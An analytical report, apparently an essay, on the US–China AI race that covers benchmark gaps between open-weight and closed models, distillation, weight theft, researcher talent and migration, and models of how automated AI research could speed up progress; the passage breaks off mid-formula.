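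Other studies compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is close to a comparison between countries, because Chinese developers made all ten of the highest-scoring open-weight models in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

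In hacking, the gap narrowed instead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

### Why the measurements disagree

Changing the tests can move the gap as much as a new model does. The table follows the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index over 20 months. The challenger is the strongest open-weight model at each date, except in the last row, where it is the strongest Chinese model, whether open-weight or not.

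| Date | Leading model | Chinese challenger | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 | DeepSeek V3, 22 | 13 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| June 2026, after a change of tests | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 | 16 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| December 2026, after another change | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

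When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its tests in June, GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 52 to 44, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 11 although neither model had changed. The October change made private tests the majority of the index and added more real software engineering and scientific research. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old tests and 12th under the new ones.

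Much of the jump from three points to 18 therefore came from the change in tests. 祁 still thinks the new tests are fairer, because they measure whether a model can finish long, difficult work and so reveal a real weakness that the older tests hid.

Private tests tend to show a larger gap between open and closed models, since developers cannot prepare for questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months on public ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. However, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis scores and found a gap of almost ten months in December 2024 and two to three and a half months since.

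Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is the least useful form. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 per cent on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 99, but on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, they scored 44 and 78. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, it can't measure how far ahead the leader is.

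### A gap in months and a gap in ability

The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when models are improving faster, so the difference can grow even if the lag stays the same. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous analyst, reports that the length of software job a model can finish has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a model eight months behind can handle jobs a quarter as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to two months, a model with the same eight-month lag could handle jobs only a sixteenth as long.

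The estimated lead also depends on whether one looks backwards or forwards. The usual measure is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best. By this measure, scaling01 put Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The other measure is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. Extending the trend of Chinese scores, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. This depends on the trend continuing, and the essay gives a range from under nine months to more than 14.

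Both measures can miss unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company gave the model to selected organisations on 7 April and released Fable 5, which has similar ability, to the public on 9 June. For those three and a half months, anyone comparing public models would have underestimated what Anthropic had. The forecast lag behind Mythos Preview is more than 12 months if counted from February.

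Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released, so the lead from unreleased American models can't simply be added to the gap between released ones. scaling01 thinks American companies hold models back for longer, partly because they test them more thoroughly for safety, and suggests this could add about a month to the true gap.

### How rivals learn from the leader

Rivals can copy a published method in full. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone with chips and data could use it. Leading companies now publish much less about their best models, but rivals still learn from a release that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one runner had done it.

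OpenAI's o1 reasoned at length before answering, and within months several other developers had similar models, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Followers avoid trying many ideas that fail, but they still have to work out which details matter and then spend about three months training a new model. During that time, the leader also makes progress.

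An open-weight release gives other developers the whole model in a day. But American companies rarely publish the weights of their best models, so the models that spread this way are mostly Chinese, and American companies can study them too. Size also limits who can use them. Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and answering questions would take more. Developers can also stop publishing weights. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was keeping more of its models closed.

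Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, but nobody has measured its value well. Researchers move both ways between China and the United States, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so China may lose more than it gains. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on training their final models. They would have little reason to run so many experiments if they could learn complete training methods from gossip and new recruits.

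### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a leading model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. The follower sends the leading model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In the strict sense, distillation also uses the probabilities that the leading model assigned to other possible answers, but companies usually hide most of these, so followers work mainly from the text of the answers.

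Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold, though it admits the evidence is patchy. If a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute got four times as much out of each chip, the rival would still have 2.5 times as much effective compute.

The data needed to copy much of a model's ability are cheap. About four billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability to another model. At $4.50 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, four billion tokens would cost $18,000. Even at ten times that price, they would cost far less than the research behind the model being copied. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

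DeepSeek's own experiments show how much survives the copying. The company used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI lists the results:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy in Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
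| Copy in Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy in Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled copy kept 86 per cent of R1's score on the easier mathematics test and 36 per cent on the harder one. A distilled model can therefore look close to the original on easy tests but fail at the work people want the best model for. Models also learn long tasks largely by trial and error, so a follower still has to build practice tasks and use compute to train on them.

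A follower can copy only what the leader lets customers see. American companies block many requests for cyber attacks, which may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its general scores suggested, an explanation The Decoder also raises. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models, with their safeguards off, gained the ability to run any code they chose in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

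American companies are now trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists this crackdown and the export controls among the reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. How much the crackdown will hurt Chinese developers depends on how much of their recent progress came from distillation, which nobody outside the companies knows. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could training aimed at well-known tests, or the relative ease of following known methods compared with discovering new ones.

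### Stolen models and captured weapons

A rival that stole a model's weights would gain everything the model can do. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A spy service that obtained the weights of a more valuable model would keep it secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

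Large model files take longer to steal over a network, which gives defenders some time to notice. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3 over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than six hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic from the computers storing the model to a hundredth of that speed, copying it would take 26 days. These limits would not stop an employee who can carry the model out on a disk.

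A thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards, train it further and distil it as much as it liked, and the owner could not cut off access. But the stolen file does not contain the training data, the record of experiments or the people who would build the next version. A country seven months behind would catch up on the day of the theft, then start to fall behind again with the leader's next release unless it could steal that model too.

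Captured weapons had a similar limit. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet far east, and Soviet engineers took one apart to copy it. Even with a complete aircraft, they had to find or develop the materials, instruments and production methods needed to build it, and their version first flew in 1947. Stolen weights are more useful than a captured bomber because the thief can run thousands of copies at once on chips it already owns, but they don't help it make more chips.

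### Why it is harder to overtake than to catch up

A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but to get ahead it needs something the leader does not have. Suppose a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute and invents a method that gets three times as much useful work from each chip. Its disadvantage shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, but returns to tenfold once the rival adopts the method. The smaller developer could take the lead only with a more than tenfold improvement that the rival failed to copy.

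Large companies can usually copy a smaller developer's ideas. DeepSeek invented a way to store a model's memory of a conversation in much less space, and a way to train models with less computing power by comparing several of their answers to the same question. It published both, and any American company can use them on far more chips. Rivals reproduced o1 and AlphaFold 2 in months, while a large data centre takes a year or two to build. If a small developer has a brilliant idea, a larger company will therefore probably be the first to run it at full scale.

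Some ideas also favour large companies from the start. Epoch AI points out that the transformer saves more compute in larger training runs, and that developers need many chips to test whether a method works at scale. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced the transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

A small developer might still win. A failed training run costs it less, so it can take risks that a company in the middle of a giant run would avoid. If it kept a large enough breakthrough secret, it could stay ahead until somebody else found the same thing. Epoch AI considers this possible but unlikely for a developer with a tenth of the compute.

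The measured gap is about what we would expect if the two countries had nearly the same ideas and different numbers of chips. At the rate of progress that Forethought cites, a sevenfold shortage of compute puts a country about nine months behind, or six if distillation halves the shortage. Wang's estimate of the lead is also six to nine months. The agreement may be partly luck, because all of these numbers are rough.

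### DeepSeek's R1 and what came after

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1, and let anyone download the weights. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the shock of R1's release wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology companies. Many investors had assumed that only companies with enormous data centres could build such a model, and some now concluded that America's advantage in chips no longer mattered much.

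The American lead soon reappeared. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the strongest Chinese models of late 2025, scored 145.

R1 had a more lasting effect inside China. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of its next model and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far when CAISI tested it in November 2025, and CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level. Gul contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Having so many companies makes China's position less dependent on any one of them, but it also divides a small supply of chips among more companies.

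In July 2026 the events of January 2025 seemed to repeat. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had "all but erased" the American lead, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. A week later, British and American government testers found that it was far behind at hacking. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the hacking test "The Last Ones", while the best American models completed 28.5. By early December, after new American releases and a change in the tests Artificial Analysis used for its index, no Chinese model was in the index's top ten.

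## Do a few elite researchers matter more than many trained people?

In the Second World War, Germany and Japan generally kept their best pilots in combat until they died or could no longer fly. The United States brought many of its best pilots home after a tour of duty to teach new ones, as HistClo's *World War II European air campaign Luftwaffe pilot training* describes. By mid-1944 most American naval pilots had 500 to 600 flying hours before they saw combat, according to Tillman, in *1942*. A German fighter pilot's training included only 107 to 112 hours, according to Lone Sentry's *Handbook on German Military Forces*, a US War Department manual of 1945. Japan started the war with about 800 superb naval pilots. By mid-1944 its carriers had a few excellent pilots and many who were no match for the Americans, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Forager and the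 Battle of the Philippine Sea*.

A few outstanding researchers probably matter more to AI than a few outstanding pilots did to the air war, because one good idea can improve every copy of a model. But these researchers come from a much larger pool of trained people, and China's pool is growing faster than America's.

### The case for elites

Small groups have made some of the most important advances. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The same 31 researchers appear on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers.

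Companies pay for AI talent as if a few people made an enormous difference. The figures below are rough estimates from Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) and one of its earlier articles.

| Position | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher in the United States | About $50,000 |
| Junior researcher at DeepSeek | $100,000–200,000 |
| Junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic | About $350,000 |
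| Most researchers at leading American companies | About $1 million |
| The most sought-after researchers | Over $30 million |

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to senior staff at rival companies, according to an article on the news site Magzter. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something.

High pay does not prove that the best researchers are hundreds of times better than the rest. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several weaker people cannot replace a stronger one. Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions, because one improvement to a model can reach a billion users and companies have too few chips to test every idea.

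Epoch AI gives a simplified example in which a company can run ten large experiments at a time. An outstanding researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring additional very good researchers does not help if they all get the same two insights, so the company will pay a great deal for the outstanding researcher, who gets a third.

The cost of chips makes this kind of judgement valuable. If a company spends $5 billion a year on experiments, someone who makes those experiments one per cent more productive is worth $50 million a year.

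However, the example assumes that the very good researchers all miss the same things. If each instead had an independent one-in-five chance of learning from any experiment, two of them together would learn from an average of 3.6 experiments in ten, more than the outstanding researcher's three. Researchers who studied at the same universities and read the same papers probably share blind spots, as copies of one AI model do. A company might therefore gain as much from hiring people with different backgrounds as from hiring one outstanding researcher.

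Employers also pay top researchers partly for things other than research ability. Top researchers often manage teams, and they know the results of expensive experiments that their next employer has not run.

### The case for breadth

Most of the people who build a model are not famous. DeepSeek's seven papers have 356 authors, more than 11 times the size of the core team. OpenAI credited 265 people on the system card for o1, which describes how the company tested the model. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, these people had an average of 4,403 citations each, but the median was only 338. A few very well-known researchers worked with many who were young or had published little.

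These larger teams prepare data, write software, keep thousands of chips working together and test the results. After the model is released, other engineers have to connect it to customers' systems and repair what breaks. A company that cannot do these jobs gains little from an excellent training method, and companies that adopt AI need far more people with similar skills.

Training more people also produces more elite researchers. If ability follows the same bell curve in two countries and one trains ten times as many people, it will have ten times as many above any given standard. But its best researcher will be only slightly better than the other country's. The best of 10,000 people is typically about 3.9 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. A larger pool therefore helps a country that needs several hundred excellent researchers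 more than one relying on a single genius.

### Where top researchers train and work

The best-known data come from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank that studies relations with China. It sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one paper in five, and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports the results for 2019, when the sample had 675 researchers, and for 2022.

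| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

In 2019, 56 per cent of the authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. By 2022 that share had fallen to roughly a third, an estimate that combines the table with a figure from KrASIA. Its article *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 per cent of top researchers at American organisations that year had graduated from Chinese universities.

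Chinese graduates working in America, however, made up about 16 per cent of all the sampled authors in both years. China was producing many more top researchers than before, and almost all of the additional researchers stayed there.

More recent data also show China's growing importance. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main centres. It counted the institutions on each paper instead of sampling authors, so its results cannot be added to the table.

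China's lead is largest in the quantity of research. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China produced 17.8 per cent of the world's English-language AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3 per cent, although the country was unknown for 39 per cent of publications. The United States still had more of the 100 most-cited publications, but its total fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Papers with authors in both countries count once for each.

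Publications are becoming a worse guide to who has the best researchers, because leading companies now keep much of their work secret. Companies working without universities produced 19 of the 100 most-cited publications in 2022 but only six in 2024, even though companies were building a growing share of the most important models. America's strongest researchers work mainly at leading companies, so publication counts probably understate America's position.

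### Who stays and who leaves

Sheehan and Zhuang also traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. The 87 stayed through long visa delays, a pandemic that cut travel, and American investigations of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

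Dan Wang argues in Freedom Frequency that higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues attract Chinese researchers to America. Starting pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice DeepSeek's, even after allowing for China's lower cost of living, according to Epoch AI. American companies can afford this because they have much more money. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Fortune (2026). America's advantage in money and chips therefore helps it attract the best people as well as train the best models.

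The ten who went to China had more influence than a migration count shows, because the count weights all hundred researchers equally. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, has an undergraduate degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Yang started Moonshot AI in 2023, and three years later its Kimi K3 briefly ranked third in the world.

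Keeping researchers who are already in America is different from attracting new ones. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Arrivals were therefore still at about 55 per cent of their 2017 level a year earlier, and about half of the total fall came in a single year, which could turn out to be an exception. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and Fortune notes that more researchers were still arriving than leaving.

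A country can rely for a long time on the researchers it already has. But if arrivals from abroad stay low, the United States will depend increasingly on people who came before 2025 and on those it trains at home.

### What DeepSeek's authors show

Studies of DeepSeek's authors do not support the claim, made in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, that a team educated entirely in China built the company's model. Some commentators had concluded from DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that China no longer needed American universities.

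*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55 per cent) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. An update (Hoover Institution, 2026) added two more papers, which brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

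More than half of DeepSeek's authors had therefore never worked or studied abroad, a large change from the time when ambitious Chinese researchers had to leave. But 80 had been at an American institution at some point, and they were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations. Experience abroad was also more common in the core team, where only ten of the 31 people had spent their entire careers in China.

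The update found that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 per cent of their group stayed in America. These findings are compatible because the two groups were selected differently. People who write a Chinese company's papers are likely to live in China, while a sample of people already working in America leaves out anyone who had gone home earlier. Neither figure measures how likely a typical Chinese student who goes to America is to stay.

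### Graduates and students

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China awarded more bachelor's degrees and doctorates in AI-related subjects than the United States, and that both totals were growing faster in China. Nearly half of the people earning AI-related doctorates in the United States were not American citizens, so the American figures depend partly on foreign students continuing to come.

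US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard (2026) reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 per cent. Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs.

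The fall will not affect the number of leading researchers for years, since a student who starts a first degree in 2026 might finish a doctorate around 2035. It may also have little effect on the elite if the students who leave are mostly those who wanted a safe, well-paid job. The 27 per cent fall in graduate programmes is more worrying because those programmes train future researchers, although many of their students are taking master's degrees and do not plan to do research.

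### Was talent the real lesson of the Manhattan Project?

Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, argue that people who want a short, government-funded dash for advanced AI have misunderstood how America built the atomic bomb. In their view, the bomb resulted from decades of scientific culture, open exchange with allies and public spending on basic science, and America benefited when talented physicists fled the Nazis. They believe China is now following this example by investing in talent and steady research funding.

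The atomic bomb needed both refugee physicists and American industry. In 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of the right kind of uranium instead of tonnes, which made it seem practical to build one during the war. Britain could not spare the factories to act on the calculation, so it joined the American project.

The argument about public funding is weaker. Before the war, the US government paid for little basic research outside agriculture, and universities relied mainly on private foundations and their own money. Large, steady federal funding for science came after the war, partly because the bomb and radar had shown what scientists could do.

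The argument is stronger as advice for the present. *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* (Cobb, 2026) reports that China carried out more research and development than the United States for the first time in 2024. The National Science Board, which oversees America's main agency for basic science, published that finding in May 2026, ten days after all 22 of its members were dismissed. Long (2026), in *Don't Push STEM Talent Out*, warns that the Trump administration's proposed budget for 2027 would cut the agencies that many new American doctorate-holders depend on for work. Private companies can pay for research that leads to products, but they are less likely to train students for a decade without knowing who will employ them.

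### How far researchers resemble pilots

Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake, two Japanese naval aviators quoted in a Hoover Institution essay on Japan's naval air force, wrote after the war that a limited number of brilliant pilots could not defeat an unlimited number of "able" ones. Their argument depends on the facts that each pilot could fly only one aircraft at a time and that combat kept killing pilots, neither of which applies to researchers.

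A researcher's idea can improve every copy of a model at once. A thousand average researchers therefore cannot always replace one who has a better idea, whereas a thousand average pilots could certainly defeat one ace. But rivals usually work out the idea within months, and they can then use it without hiring the person who had it.

Armies lose skilled people when they are killed, while AI companies lose researchers to rivals, which can be worse because the rival gains them. If two countries have 100 top researchers each, one death makes the balance 99 to 100, but one move to the other country makes it 99 to 101. Most of the expensive recruitment so far has been between American companies, however, which does not change the national balance. Magzter reports that eight of 12 recruits to a new Meta laboratory had graduated from universities in mainland China, so Meta's hiring from its American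 rivals was partly a competition for researchers educated in China.

Aircraft designers are a closer match for AI researchers than pilots are, because a better design improved every aircraft built to it. Having more engineers helped the Americans here too. According to the Hoover Institution, Japan had so few engineers that it took twice as long as the United States to develop a new aircraft. Its small group of excellent designers created the Zero, an outstanding fighter in 1941, but could not replace it quickly enough. The navy still relied on the Zero at the end of the war, when American engineers had produced several fighters that were more powerful.

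Professors train new researchers, much as the American pilots who were sent home to teach trained new pilots. Companies that hire professors gain their research but leave fewer people to train the next generation. Of the 87 Chinese-born researchers who stayed in America, 40 were professors in 2025 and 41 worked for companies. Many of those at companies had moved from universities since 2019. America has so far kept a large share of the group in teaching, but universities cannot match offers of several million dollars.

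### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that write programs and run experiments could make the judgement of the best researchers more valuable. If agents can carry out any experiment within a day, a researcher's main job is to decide which experiments get the chips, and one person with good judgement can direct hundreds of agents. Epoch AI expects the best researchers' pay to rise further for this reason. Researchers who mainly carry out other people's ideas would lose the most.

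Elite researchers could matter less if AI systems learn to both choose and run experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that a model already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight research tasks. A company could then copy good judgement as cheaply as it copies the rest of the model, so that judgement would no longer be scarce. Human judgement might become more valuable for a few years, while agents can run experiments but not choose them well, and then quickly lose its value.

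How far AI would speed up research depends on whether today's large pay differences reflect similarly large differences in productivity. If the best researchers are 100 times as productive as average ones, an AI system that matched the best would be far more useful than one that matched the average. If small differences in ability explain most of the pay gap, as Rosen's theory allows, the two systems would produce more similar results.

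Either change would make a large research workforce less valuable and chips more valuable, which would favour the United States. China's larger number of engineers would still help it put AI to use in factories, hospitals and offices.

Automation could also reduce the number of future experts. Today's leading researchers learned which experiments were worth running by carrying out many that failed. If companies give that work to AI systems and stop hiring juniors, fewer people will gain the experience needed to direct the systems or notice their mistakes. The shortage would appear only when today's researchers retire, and training replacements would take years.

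## Could automated AI research turn a small lead into a large one?

Unlike a better tank in the Second World War, a better AI model can help build its successor, because it can do some of the work involved, such as writing code, planning experiments and interpreting the results. If AI took over all of this work, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one. Whether it would depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and on how much research needs extra chips. By late 2026 AI did much of the engineering in AI research, but tests gave conflicting results on how well it could do the rest.

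### How the feedback works

Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips and uses some of them to run AI systems that do research. The research produces better software, meaning everything except the chips, including training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools. With better software, the same chips can run more AI systems or more capable ones, which do more research and improve the software again. If this loop makes AI progress accelerate without additional chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

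But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a simple example to show both effects. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI systems. The table continues the example for four doublings. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the fading run, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating run.

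| Doubling | AI systems at work | Fading: papers needed | Fading: months taken | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 80 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 5.5 |

Ideas get harder to find in both runs. Progress still speeds up in the accelerating run because each doubling takes only 50% more work than the one before, while the number of AI systems doubles. If every doubling followed this pattern, the software would become infinitely good after eight months. Real software must have limits, so progress would eventually slow.

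Eth and Davidson express the condition as a single number, r, which is how many times software performance doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and the software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and the software reaches the same level in about ten weeks.

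### Is r above 1?

The best data come from programs that recognise images. Epoch AI compared the growth in these programs' efficiency between 2012 and 2022 with the growth in the number of researchers in the field, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also allow for improvements that make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

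A later estimate, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by Davidson and Houlden, is lower, with a middle value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The paper starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and raises it to about 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because developers improve models after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 1.2, because the number of chips would stay fixed and because returns get worse as software approaches its limits.

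The upward adjustments almost triple the original measurement, but the downward ones more than cancel that increase. Most of the adjustments depend on small experiments, comparisons with other fields and judgement, and a modest change to any of them could move r across the threshold. The evidence makes acceleration plausible, but not much more likely than not.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

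Davidson and Houlden also simulated how fast AI would improve once it could do all AI research. They imagined a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times as much research labour. Progress would speed up by much less, because many AI systems would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments. Drawing on researchers' guesses and simple economic models, they assumed that software would initially improve between two and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a middle value of eight.

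They ran the simulation many times with different values for this speed-up, for r and for the limits of software:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of squeezing it into one year | Chance of squeezing it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress would be roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Only about half of recent progress came from software, and the simulation adds no chips, so three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software improvements. An eightfold speed-up would deliver those improvements in nine months, even if the pace rose no further.

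The 60 per cent forecast depends heavily on the initial jump in speed, because with Forethought's middle values each doubling would at first take only about three per cent less time than the one before. Acceleration matters more for fitting ten years of progress into one, which would require software to improve, on average, 20 times as fast as it does now.

Both forecasts start from the day AI can do all AI research and do not estimate when that will be. They also assume that nobody pauses to test the new systems for safety and that no law slows the work. Earlier AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements by then, leaving fewer for the fully automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which automation arrives gradually and got broadly similar results, but they have little confidence in the exact numbers.

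### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve or build the chips it runs on. This would create two more feedback loops, which Forethought expects to start later and run more slowly than the one in software:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible improvement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a model, less for small changes | About 50% | 10¹²-fold | Existing chips and the best software |
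| Chip design | Many months to get new designs through factories | About 65% | 10⁶-fold | Chip companies and their suppliers |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth | Mines, power stations, construction and robots |

The feedback loops that depend most on industry are more likely to accelerate. Robots that can build and run a factory can also build more robots, so doubling the inputs roughly doubles the output. Any improvement in the robots' design adds to that. In software, each doubling needs new ideas. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent if AI automates both software research and chip design, and at 90 per cent if it also automates chip production.

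The order in which the loops start affects which country benefits. A software explosion would probably happen in the United States, because it has most of the chips and the leading developers. Faster chip design would also give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China's factories, power stations and speed of construction would help it most in chip production, where the Gulf states would also benefit from their money and light regulation. China would therefore gain most from its industrial mass if progress in software alone soon faded.

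### The compute objection

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If a company had 900 times as much research labour but no more chips, each unit of labour would have a nine-hundredth as much computing power as before. Better planning would avoid some wasted experiments, but after that the researchers would have to wait for chips. As the easy ideas ran out, they would need more experiments for each improvement.

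Economists describe how far one resource can replace another with a formula. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research. Let L be the amount of research labour, K the amount of compute and Y the speed of software progress, each equal to 1 today:

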